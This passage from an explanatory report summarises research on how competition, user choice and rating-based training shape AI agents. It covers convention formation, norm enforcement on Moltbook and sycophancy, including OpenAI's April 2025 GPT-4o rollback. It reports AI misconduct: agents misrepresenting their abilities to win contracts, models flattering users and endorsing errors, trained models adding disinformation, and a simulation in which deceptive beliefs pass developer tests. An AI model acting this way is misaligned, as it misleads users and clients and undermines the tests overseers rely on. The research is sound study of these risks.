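*An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior* (2023) had already treated a sentence as something an agent inherits. Each agent's "gene" was a short English description of its personality, which a language model used to choose moves in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game that tempts each player to betray the other. To create mutations, the researchers had the model rephrase the description as slightly more cooperative or more selfish. They therefore chose the direction in which agents could vary, while the later experiments gave the model much more freedom.

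Competition can also change agents without replacing any of them. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), pairs of agents with private lists of abilities competed for clients' work in 50 invented scenarios and revised their own strategies as they went. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, the agents came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so. No agent multiplied or disappeared, so this was a kind of learning rather than natural selection.

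### Users who copy successful peers

Selection can also happen through users' choices. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who each chose one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and told it to play either for the group or for itself. Each model had already written 512 strategies for each attitude in each game and converted them to code, so the simulation could run without querying the models again.

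In the public goods game, players can keep a unit or put it into a pot, which doubles and pays out equally to everyone. In the collective risk game, everyone receives a benefit if at least half the players contribute. In the common resource game, players harvest from a stock that collapses if too many of them take a large share. After every four games, each user looked at one other user chosen at random and might copy that user's model and attitude. The chance of copying was 50 per cent if their earnings were equal, and could rise to 73 per cent if the other user had earned far more. The table shows the results after 2,000 rounds of copying, averaged over 100 simulations. Welfare is 0 per cent at the worst possible total payoff and 100 per cent at the best.

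| Game | Groups of 4: users choosing the collective attitude | Groups of 4: welfare | Groups of 64: users choosing the collective attitude | Groups of 64: welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Large groups did badly in every game. In the public goods game, a player who contributes a unit gets half of it back in a group of 4, but only 1/32 of it in a group of 64. Willis and colleagues suggest that group selection also helps small groups. If half of all users choose the collective attitude, about one in 16 groups of 4 will consist entirely of such users, but almost no groups of 64 will. Members of an all-collective group earn well enough for others to copy them.

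Users' instructions did not reliably predict what their agents did. In the common resource game with groups of 4, 41 per cent of users ended up with Gemini and the selfish attitude, yet welfare was 91 per cent. Even Gemini's selfish strategies tended to preserve the stock in groups that small.

When Willis and colleagues made users more responsive to differences in earnings, the share choosing the collective attitude generally fell, and large groups still fared worse than small ones. The simulation leaves out brand loyalty, switching costs and communication between agents, all of which could slow the shift toward selfishness. The simulated developers also never retrain their models in response to users' choices.

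### Tests that reward the wrong beliefs

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) studies selection across generations of models in a mathematical simulation that uses no language model. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has two numbers. Its alignment signal measures how well it does on a developer's tests, and its true value measures how much good it does in the world. ("Value" here means worth, not what a model cares about.) Models that score well on the tests leave more successors. A belief is deceptive if it scores well but does harm.

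How many beliefs are deceptive depends on the correlation between the two numbers, ρ. If both follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the deceptive share before any selection is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π.

The deceptive share is 25 per cent if the tests are unrelated to true value (ρ = 0), about 10 per cent if ρ is 0.8, and zero if ρ is 1. In the simplest simulation with ρ = 0, selection raised this share to about 35 per cent, because it removes beliefs that score badly and half of those that score well are harmful.

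Successors in that simulation were exact copies. When Eicher let them replace some beliefs with new ones, strong selection raised the average test score to 0.96, compared with 0.70 without mutation. Average true value was slightly lower under strong selection than under weak selection (−0.083 against −0.058). The tests in this experiment were a poor measure of how much good a belief did, so raising scores brought no benefit.

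Eicher then tried several remedies. Making the test scores track true value better reduced deception but lowered the scores, which a company would see as a loss. Used alone, aiming new test questions at common deceptive beliefs lowered true value. Combining both remedies with mutation cut the deceptive share by about 9 points and raised true value, with no significant loss of test scores. Eicher did not simulate the measures in pairs, so it is unclear which of them the result depends on.

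The percentages don't apply to any real developer, because Eicher chose the values of ρ instead of estimating them from real tests. The beliefs also act independently and their worth never changes, whereas real models seem to learn behaviors in bundles. But the general mechanism doesn't depend on these details. Tests affect true value only to the extent that the two are correlated, and the same was true of the token market and accuracy.

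### Whether the agents' values changed

None of these experiments altered a model's weights. Selection acted on system prompts in the arithmetic market, on strategies in the donor game, and on users' choices of model and attitude in the study of 512 users. In the alignment simulation, it acted on abstract beliefs, which stand in for whatever real models pass on.

By the test applied earlier to the shop's assistant, the silent calculators had not acquired new values or even new dispositions. Deleting the prompt would restore an agent that got about 37 per cent of its answers right. Unlike the farmers who came through selection, who did hold farming values, the surviving agents had only a prompt telling them to be quiet.

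The change could arguably be called a disposition of the agent, if "agent" means the model together with its prompt. If a company never deletes the prompt, the agent behaves the same way every day, and customers can't tell whether the behavior comes from the weights or the instructions. But a disposition, in the sense used here, has to appear in more than one kind of situation, and the experiment tested only arithmetic. An agent that is terse when doing arithmetic may or may not be terse when answering a worried customer.

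Some of a model's tendencies may also not change with its prompt. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 language models and compared the answers with the survey responses of about 95,000 people. Each model's answers varied between attempts but stayed around a stable centre. For many leading models, the answers varied less than those of the population of any country in the survey. Zhang and colleagues concluded that some values shift with a change of prompt, while others change only if a developer changes the weights. If so, a market that selects prompts can change a model's conduct only within limits. However, the evidence comes from answers to survey-style questions, which may not match a model's conduct at work.

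Selection among prompts could still affect weights indirectly. If a developer saw that most of its customers prompted the model to be terse, it might train the next model to be terse without being prompted. Economic pressure would then have produced a lasting disposition, but only because the developer chose to respond to that pressure.

### Which traits move together

An economy can change traits it never rewards if they are correlated with traits it does reward, so anyone making an era-based forecast also needs to know which traits are connected. Human psychology probably changed much less than the economy between the farming and industrial eras, so traits connected in one era were likely to be connected in the next, but in AI systems the connections depend on the model.

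Research on fine-tuning gives the best evidence about these connections. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained five models to give unsafe advice on one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often they gave unsafe advice on others, such as home repairs. The more strongly a model learned the behaviour in one subject, the more often it gave unsafe advice on others. For each pair of subjects, the results from all five models fell close to a single line on a scale that stretches out differences near 0 and 100 per cent. The models came from four families, so the connections may vary less between models than the donor game suggests.

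However, developers may be able to weaken some of these connections. A language model does its calculations in a stack of layers, and developers can choose to adjust only some of them. When Mukherjee and colleagues adjusted only the last three layers, models could still learn the unsafe behaviour but carried less of it into other subjects. Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what pleases them, spread to new subjects almost completely whichever layers they adjusted. A forecaster would therefore need to know which connections developers can weaken.

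At least some of these connections exist before any fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a small set of internal patterns in one model that linked bad conduct in four unrelated areas. Blocking those patterns during fine-tuning reduced misconduct outside the training subject from 27.7 per cent of answers to none. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the likely origin of similar patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fictional villains tend to be bad in several ways at once, and models may have learned from them to associate different kinds of bad conduct.

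A defender of the forecast could reply that if models learn from human writing which traits belong together, economic pressure may shift the same groups of traits in models as in people. Some evidence supports this. When *Value Portrait* (2025) steered GPT-4o toward valuing power, the model's score for achievement rose by 0.49 and its score for universalism, or concern for everyone's welfare, fell by 1.10. A standard psychological theory of human values predicts both changes. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) reports that models told to hold particular values reproduced human correlations among values. In both cases, though, the models may have been imitating people with those values, which requires only knowledge of how such people behave.

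The resemblance is also incomplete. The same psychological theory treats security and self-direction as opposed, but *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (2025) found that a language model represented them in similar ways. Pressure toward caution might therefore make such a model more independent, whereas the theory predicts that it would make a person less so.

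Two countries could therefore have the same economy but AI agents that behave differently. Suppose companies in both reward speed, but agents in one country must work out every sum in writing, while agents in the other have calculators. Competition would make the first country's agents careless, while the second country's would stay accurate.

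## Whether AI systems enforce norms on one another

An economy can also change its members' behaviour without selecting among them. In farming villages, neighbours enforced customs through reputation, shame and fear of punishment, pressures that in Hanson's account weighed most on the poor. If AI agents put similar pressure on one another, they could change each other's behaviour in ways no developer had planned.

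Such pressure could involve three things. Agents may settle on a convention, a shared way of doing something. They may punish those who break a rule, even when punishing leaves them worse off. They may also internalise a rule, holding it as their own and following it when nobody is checking. A convention such as driving on the left hardly needs punishment, because drivers who ignore it are likely to crash, but a rule against hoarding grain does need it, because hoarders gain by breaking the rule.

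An agent can pick up a convention if it remembers a few recent encounters. Punishment deters only an agent with something to lose, and a bad reputation matters only if others can recognise the agent next time. Internalising a rule requires a change in the agent that lasts after it leaves the group. People have the memory, recognisable identity and property that these require, but a language model starts each conversation from the same weights and has them only if someone supplies them.

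### Conventions among language models

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) tested whether agents could form a convention without a leader. In each experiment, 24 agents ran on the same language model. The researchers repeatedly drew two agents at random and had each pick a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if they picked the same letter and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt included a record of its last five encounters but didn't mention that the agent belonged to a larger group.

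In three of the four models tested, the whole group was using a single letter by the fifteenth round. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement. In the detailed data for Llama 3.1, an agent that had matched its partner repeated its letter 99.4 per cent of the time, and one that had not matched switched letters 97.3 per cent of the time. These tendencies are enough to spread a letter through a group.

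Incentives don't explain why some letters won more often than others. Q and M earned the same reward, and Llama 3.1 agents with no memory picked each about half the time. By the third encounter, however, they picked M 56 per cent of the time. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M in 85 per cent of cases, but one that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q in only 45 per cent. The bias therefore came from the model, and a test of single agents without memories would have missed it.

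Ashery and colleagues then took groups that had already agreed on one letter and added agents that always used the other. The newcomers had to make up from 2 to 67 per cent of the group to change its convention, depending on the model and the letter. In a comparable experiment with people, the threshold was about 25 per cent. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured letter without any newcomers.

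No agent in these groups had a reason to cheat, since each gained only by matching its partner. The experiment therefore shows that language models can coordinate, but not that they would enforce a rule that an agent could gain by breaking.

### Paying to punish

Economists also study enforcement with the public goods game, in which players earn more by free riding. People usually contribute a fair amount at first and less as the rounds go on. If they can pay to punish free riders, they tend to contribute more.

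In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents at a time play 15 rounds of a public goods game. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens, joined one of two groups, and decided how much to put into its group's pot. The pot was multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among the group's members. In one of the groups, members also received 20 tokens that they could keep or spend on rewarding or punishing one another. Each token spent either gave another member one token or took away three.

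Punishment should work well under these rules. If all seven agents are in the group with sanctions, an agent that withholds its 20 tokens receives about 4.6 fewer tokens from the pot, for a net gain of 15.4. If each of the other six spends one token punishing it, it loses 18 and ends up worse off than if it had contributed. Once agents expect this, nobody needs to spend tokens on punishment. Rewards alone would make contributing worthwhile only if each contributor received about 15 tokens from the others in every round.

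Human players in the 2006 experiment on which the game is based mostly used punishment. The models mostly used rewards.

| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0.00 |
| o3-mini (high reasoning) | 12.6 | 0.88 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 0.60 |

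Llama 3.3 matched people's contributions with almost no punishment, so its agents were probably inclined to contribute anyway. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found something similar in Qwen 2.5 models, whose contributions stayed level or rose over the rounds while people's fell. Many models may not need punishment to keep contributions up, but those that did need it used it poorly. Agents running on o1-mini, which reasons at length before answering, joined the group with sanctions only 28 per cent of the time, and their contributions eventually fell to zero.

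Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran most models five times but o3-mini at its high setting only once, and all of the models are now old. They also gave the agents new identifiers every round, so no agent could build a lasting reputation.

Models punish unfairness when an experiment gives them that choice directly. In *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025), a model saw one player divide 30 dollars with another, and could then accept the split or give up some of its own 10 dollars to wipe out the first player's earnings. Several of the five models punished unfair splits at rates close to people's. But accepting and punishing were the only two options, so the result doesn't show that models would decide to punish another agent unprompted.

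In *Internal vs. External* (2026), groups of agents discussed what rules to adopt in 30 runs across three environments. They often proposed penalties, but always for the simulation or an overseer to impose. No group proposed that members punish one another at a loss to themselves, although an evolutionary search for good rules in the same study did produce such a rule. Perhaps the models had learned from modern writing to leave enforcement to administrators and police.

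Models may also set penalties too low. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), researchers assigned agents strategies for cooperating and punishing. When the model chose the size of the penalties, free riders took over by the second iteration. The agents moved to cooperative strategies when the researchers set harsher penalties.

Agents in these simulations also act as if they care about their reputation. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) reports that agents punished selfish behaviour 64.8 per cent of the time when others could see them and 48.9 per cent when they couldn't. The researchers had first checked that their agents reproduced human results, and the agents had no reputation to protect once the simulation ended, so they were probably reproducing how people behave when watched.

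Even if AI agents began to punish one another regularly, the rules they enforced might not suit their economy. *Reading the Room* (2026) points out that group enforcement can sustain almost any rule, including dress codes and greetings that do not improve the group's welfare. Step 3 of the argument therefore also requires some reason for agents to enforce the rules that farmers or foragers enforced.

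### A social network for agents

Since January 2026, researchers have also been able to watch agents outside the laboratory on Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit and intended only for AI agents. In the site's first eight months, about 185,000 active agents produced more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments, according to *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026).

Some agents on Moltbook objected to other agents' conduct. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, sorted 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments by keyword and found that posts telling other agents to do something drew a larger share of cautionary replies than other posts did. *MoltNet* (2026) examined reactions to a wave of posts about minting digital tokens. Of 60 communities that discussed the wave but weren't overrun by it, 30 contained complaints. Neither finding shows that the criticism changed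 any agent's behaviour, and Manik and Wang say they couldn't tell whether agents had carried out the instructions.

Agents rarely used downvotes, the site's own means of punishment. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days and reports only 1,084 downvotes on comments. Downvotes on posts came to 0.6 per cent of upvotes, whereas they typically make up 10 to 20 per cent of votes on Reddit. Karma, the site's measure of reputation, was almost unrelated to how active an agent was. Agents had little to lose, since participation earned them nothing, and most didn't stay long enough to build a reputation. Of those that acted at least five times, 93 per cent stopped before the study ended.

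Human operators influenced much of what the agents did. Most agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that owners install on a computer. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how owners write files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. Some owners give their agents a lot of freedom, while others use them to send spam. Moltbook also supplies a file of instructions, which agents download and follow every half hour.

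It is harder to tell which posts a person directly prompted. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tries to identify them by timing, since an agent on a schedule should post at regular intervals and a person's intervention would disrupt them. But Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 busiest agents still active at the end of their study, and many actions came less than a second apart, too fast for a person to type. Irregular timing could therefore come from a person or from a script posting in batches.

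Villagers pressure newcomers to adopt local ways. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) looked for a similar lasting adaptation in agents' behaviour on Moltbook, caused by being among other agents, and found no robust sign of it.

### Conforming and internalising

Agents in smaller experiments do adapt to a group, at least in what they say. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) had 20 agents discuss a policy, such as a neighbourhood association's plan to phase out petrol leaf blowers. In the prompts, YS gave 16 agents private reasons to oppose the policy and gave the other four agents reasons to support it. YS also told the opponents that others seemed to be in favour and instructed them to try to fit in. Across eight models and 100 scenarios, between 64 and 94 per cent of the opponents made neutral or supportive statements in public. When YS removed both the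 claim about others' views and the instruction to fit in, the range was still 52 to 92 per cent.

Another agent then voiced doubts and asked whether any others shared them. Among people, a false consensus can collapse quickly once doubters discover one another. But in seven of the eight models, opposition rose sharply in at most 26 per cent of scenarios. It never rose sharply with Kimi-K2.7, even when the dissenter announced that 80 per cent of the group privately agreed.

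*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) explains that people conform either because they think others know better or because they want acceptance and wish to avoid conflict. YS's agents seem to conform for the second reason. But their private opposition was written into the prompt, so neither their beliefs nor their public statements came from training. YS also asked for their private opinions only before the discussion, so the results don't show whether going along with the group changed those opinions.

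The readiness to go along did come from training. It appeared in every model, on many subjects and under several versions of the prompt, so it is a disposition in the sense used here. The particular norm was not a disposition, because the same agents would presumably have gone along with the opposite policy in another group. The Greek villager, by contrast, could have moved to a city and still thought that his wife should walk.

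Suppose a firm runs a thousand agents on one model, and the agents stop helping any agent that reports another's mistakes. By the afternoon, none of them reports mistakes. The model's weights are unchanged when the sessions end, so the next day's agents will report mistakes again. A farm labourer treated this way would remember it and might teach his children to keep quiet.

The lesson could survive in two ways. The firm might give each agent a file of notes that carries over between sessions, as OpenClaw does, and copy it to new agents. The new agents would then inherit the habit, just as agents in the arithmetic market inherited prompts, and the firm could end it by deleting the file. The habit might also enter the weights if the developer trained its next model on records of the agents' work, though the developer could remove those records or train against the habit.

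### Who enforces the rules now

The pressure that changed agents' conduct on Moltbook came from the company running it. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the site's instruction files to identify six changes in 40 days. Limits on how often agents could post took effect immediately. Advice to upvote good posts had no effect until the company made it a step in the checklist that agents carried out. A redesign of the checklist in March halved daily posts.

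Developers have more power to enforce norms because they can retrain a model or withdraw it. In 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update that made its model flatter users. Retraining doesn't depend on fear or shame, so it works even on a model that has nothing to lose. Customers can only rewrite the system prompt or switch to a rival's model.

The law mostly acts on the people and companies behind a model. A fine has no direct effect on a model's weights, but it matters a great deal to a company, which can lose money and reputation and will remember the penalty. The older methods of enforcement therefore still work, but on companies instead of villagers. Their effect on a model depends on what the company decides to change.

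Agents could put more direct pressure on one another if they traded for themselves and kept records of who had cheated, because an agent with a bad record would lose business. But the record would belong to an account. Unless accounts were hard to obtain, the owner could escape a bad record by opening a new account, whereas a farmer whose neighbours had stopped trusting him would have had to leave the village.

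## How customers and revenue shape AI assistants

Companies rely heavily on evidence of what customers like when deciding how to change their models. This evidence includes how people rate an assistant's answers, whether they keep using it, and whether they renew their subscriptions. Some of it goes into training, so customers' tastes can indirectly alter a model's weights.

### From a click to the weights

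OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that ChatGPT's post-training combines several reward signals, which are numerical ratings of qualities such as correctness, safety, fit with the Model Spec and appeal to users. The result of training depends on how much weight each signal gets.

Before a release, OpenAI also runs A/B tests, in which a small number of users get the new version. The company looks at how often they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which of two side-by-side answers they prefer, and how they use the product. Customers therefore have some influence over which version is released. In Price's terms, A/B testing selects among variants, while the reward signals change every variant.

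Sales and retention (the share of users who keep coming back) affect models more slowly, and they can do so without being used in training. If managers see that a warmer model keeps subscribers longer, they can ask for more warmth in the next one.

A user can click thumbs-up within seconds of reading an answer, but someone who followed bad advice may cancel their subscription months later, or may never connect the advice with what went wrong. Quick feedback is therefore plentiful and easy to train on, and it favours answers that please users immediately.

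### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, changes to how ChatGPT used its memory of each user, and an extra reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company called this an early assessment and gave no figures that would let outsiders verify it.

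A few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had said that the company focused too much on short-term feedback. That account treats users' clicks as a routine part of training, while the later one presents them as an addition. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, took the later account to mean that OpenAI had never used such a reward before. He considers it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. By either account, OpenAI gave customers' immediate approval too much weight in this version.

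OpenAI's automated tests generally gave good results, but none of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy. Users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, though they worried more about its tone than about flattery. OpenAI released the model because of the users' approval, despite the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

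By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early usage and feedback that the model was sycophantic. It changed the system prompt late that night, which quickly reduced the harm, but this was a stopgap because the sycophancy was in the model's weights. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over sycophancy even when A/B tests look good.

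This is unusually direct evidence that customers' approval can change a model's disposition, although it comes from the company that made the mistake. User feedback also helped reverse the change. People who enjoyed one flattering answer might still object when they saw how the model treated everyone.

Customer protests kept GPT-4o in use for about six more months, but OpenAI still made the final decision to retire it. In August 2025 the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Many users protested, some of whom described the older model as a friend, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests. In the compliance tests that OpenAI published that year, GPT-4o followed the Model Spec less often than any other model in the comparison, so some customers were most attached to the model that least matched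 what OpenAI wanted.

### Whether ratings reward agreement

Before the GPT-4o case, researchers already suspected that human ratings encouraged sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions when a user challenged its answers. To test whether ratings encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful answer. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected people's choices.

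Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, though any single feature changed the chance that people chose an answer by at most about 6 percentage points. People also favoured truthful answers. When Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against the model of human preferences that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

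But agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model judge both how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They did this for three sets of human ratings, including the Anthropic data. In that set, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5 per cent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collects ratings from five countries to study differences in values. The two answers were most often equally agreeable.

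The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user made a correct factual claim. The datasets differed most on inappropriate agreement. When users made moral or interpersonal claims that the judge considered invalid, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that training on ratings doesn't make models flatter users in general, and that the effect depends on who the raters are, what they rate and what instructions they get.

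Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that raters favour answers that match their own beliefs. If so, the bias should be strongest when people rate answers to their own questions. Chatbot Arena's voters do this, which fits the conjecture, though the datasets also differ in many other ways. ChatGPT users who click thumbs-up are rating answers to their own questions too. A company that replaced paid raters with customers' clicks might save money and get a more sycophantic model.

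A bias toward sycophancy that is small on average can also be large on particular questions. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer, and for each one generated 64 answers that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it. They scored the answers with publicly available reward models, which predict human ratings. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the answers that endorsed the error scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest. Training on ratings can therefore make a model more truthful on some subjects and more sycophantic on others.

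A developer's wording can also cause sycophancy when a language model grades answers by a written standard. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for standards likely to reward agreement and found that these included "supportiveness" and "empathy". A small model they trained against graders that emphasised such values agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than a model trained against graders that played them down. Customers might approve of these qualities without asking for flattery.

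Personalisation had a larger effect. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. Even a conversation with a different person raised it, while long neutral text lowered it slightly. Companies offer personalisation because customers like it, so commerce can make an assistant more sycophantic without changing its weights.

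### Choosing the best of ten

A weak preference can produce a large change if a company acts on it repeatedly. Suppose a developer prepares ten candidate versions of its next model and releases the one that users rate highest. The candidates vary in agreeableness, and the correlation between ratings and agreeableness is 0.3. If both follow a normal distribution, the best-rated of ten candidates will be about 1.54 standard deviations above the average rating. Its agreeableness will be higher than average by

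0.3 × 1.54 ≈ 0.46 standard deviations.

If the next ten candidates vary around the winner by as much as the first ten varied around their average, agreeableness rises by another 0.46 standard deviations with the next release. After five releases, it has risen by 2.3 standard deviations, a level that only about one in 100 of the original candidates would have reached. This can happen even if nobody wants an agreeable model. With a correlation of 0.1, the total rise would be about 0.8 standard deviations.

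Shapira and colleagues prove a general result for choosing the best of N answers, and the mathematics is the same for choosing among models. The average change in any trait g is

N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)),

where U is the share of candidates that score no higher than the one in question. This is the selection part of Price's equation. The quantity N × U^(N−1) takes the place of the number of descendants, and its average is 1. A candidate near the top of the ratings counts for nearly N descendants, and one near the bottom for almost none.

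The illustration assumes that nothing counteracts the increase in agreeableness. If further training removed half of the accumulated increase before each release, agreeableness would level off at about 0.46 standard deviations above its starting point, or about 1.85 if training removed only a fifth.

A developer could also correct the ratings. If it could measure agreeableness exactly, it could subtract the effect from each rating and choose the candidate with the highest corrected rating. In this example, agreeableness would then stop rising, and the chosen candidate would be 1.47 instead of 1.54 standard deviations above the average rating, a loss of less than 5 per cent. Shapira and colleagues derive a similar penalty for training, set just high enough to keep agreement with users' errors from increasing. They warn that any practical measure of agreement will make mistakes, and that a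 model may learn to exploit them. OpenAI's problem in April 2025 was more basic, because its release process had no such measure.

### Models trained to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), simulated customers, voters and social media users judge messages written by AI models. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news events. For each product, candidate or event, a model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different personalities, gave their thoughts on the messages and each chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the messages that the majority preferred.

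In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The table shows that version's results on new products, candidates and events. GPT-4o flagged the misconduct, and human evaluators checked its accuracy.

| Task and misconduct | Model | Contests won against the untrained model | Messages flagged before training | Messages flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
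| Sales: misrepresenting the product | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections: disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media: disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour also became more common in both models. Only Llama's disinformation on social media fell. Although the prompts told the models to stay truthful, one trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material, and another changed the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

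The paper's abstract reports that a 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of the training. The sales figure measures an advantage in head-to-head contests, not extra purchases. Deceptive marketing rose from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent of pitches.

In the sales task, the trained Qwen model won hardly any more contests than the untrained one, yet it misrepresented products more often, in roughly 13 of 1,024 pitches compared with 9. Customers' preferences may therefore explain only part of the increase, and training the model on its own writing may have caused some of it. A comparison model trained on randomly chosen messages would have helped to separate the two effects, as the neutral condition did in the arithmetic market.

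El and Zou also checked whether real people preferred the new pitches. These people chose the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 per cent), so the simulated audience had predicted their preferences reasonably well, though in only one of the three tasks.

The training changed the models' weights, unlike the selection among prompts in the arithmetic market. The models also showed the new tendencies with products and candidates they hadn't seen. These tendencies are closer to a disposition than the silent calculators' terseness, but El and Zou tested each model only on the kind of message it had learned to write.

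### What people choose, and what it costs them

A seller has more reason to tolerate sycophancy if customers return for it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. In conflicts where the Reddit community had judged the user to be in the wrong, the models sided with the user in 51 per cent of cases.

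The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with an assistant that either endorsed or criticised their actions. After eight rounds of conversation, those with the sycophantic assistant were about 25 per cent more convinced that they were in the right and about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9 per cent higher and said they were 13 per cent more likely to return. Similar effects appeared among 1,605 people who imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply.

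Cheng and colleagues conclude that harmful flattery drives engagement. But they measured what people said they would do, not whether they came back or cancelled a subscription. They also had no neutral assistant for comparison, and some people may have rated the critical assistant lower because it disapproved of them, rather than because they wanted flattery.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 500 people to talk briefly with a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one and one that challenged their views. The assistants were unlabelled and presented in random order. Participants then chose the one they would most like to continue talking to, and 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic assistant, compared with about a third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best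 and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging assistant more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

In a longer experiment, 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with one of the assistants every other day for three weeks or used no assistant. By the end, users of the sycophantic assistant were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among users of the neutral assistant, but spent no less time with other people. The effect on satisfaction is small, and the sycophantic assistant made people feel better after each conversation. Part of the drop in satisfaction seems to come from users comparing the people around them with the assistant, which made them feel almost as well understood.

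A company that tracks only ratings and usage would see that its customers are satisfied, but it would not see when a customer failed to apologize to someone. However, nearly half the people in the choice experiment preferred one of the other assistants, so a company could also do well by offering a balanced assistant. The evidence supports a commercial advantage for sycophancy when people talk about personal matters, but that advantage may not extend to requests such as help with a tax return.

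### What pushes back

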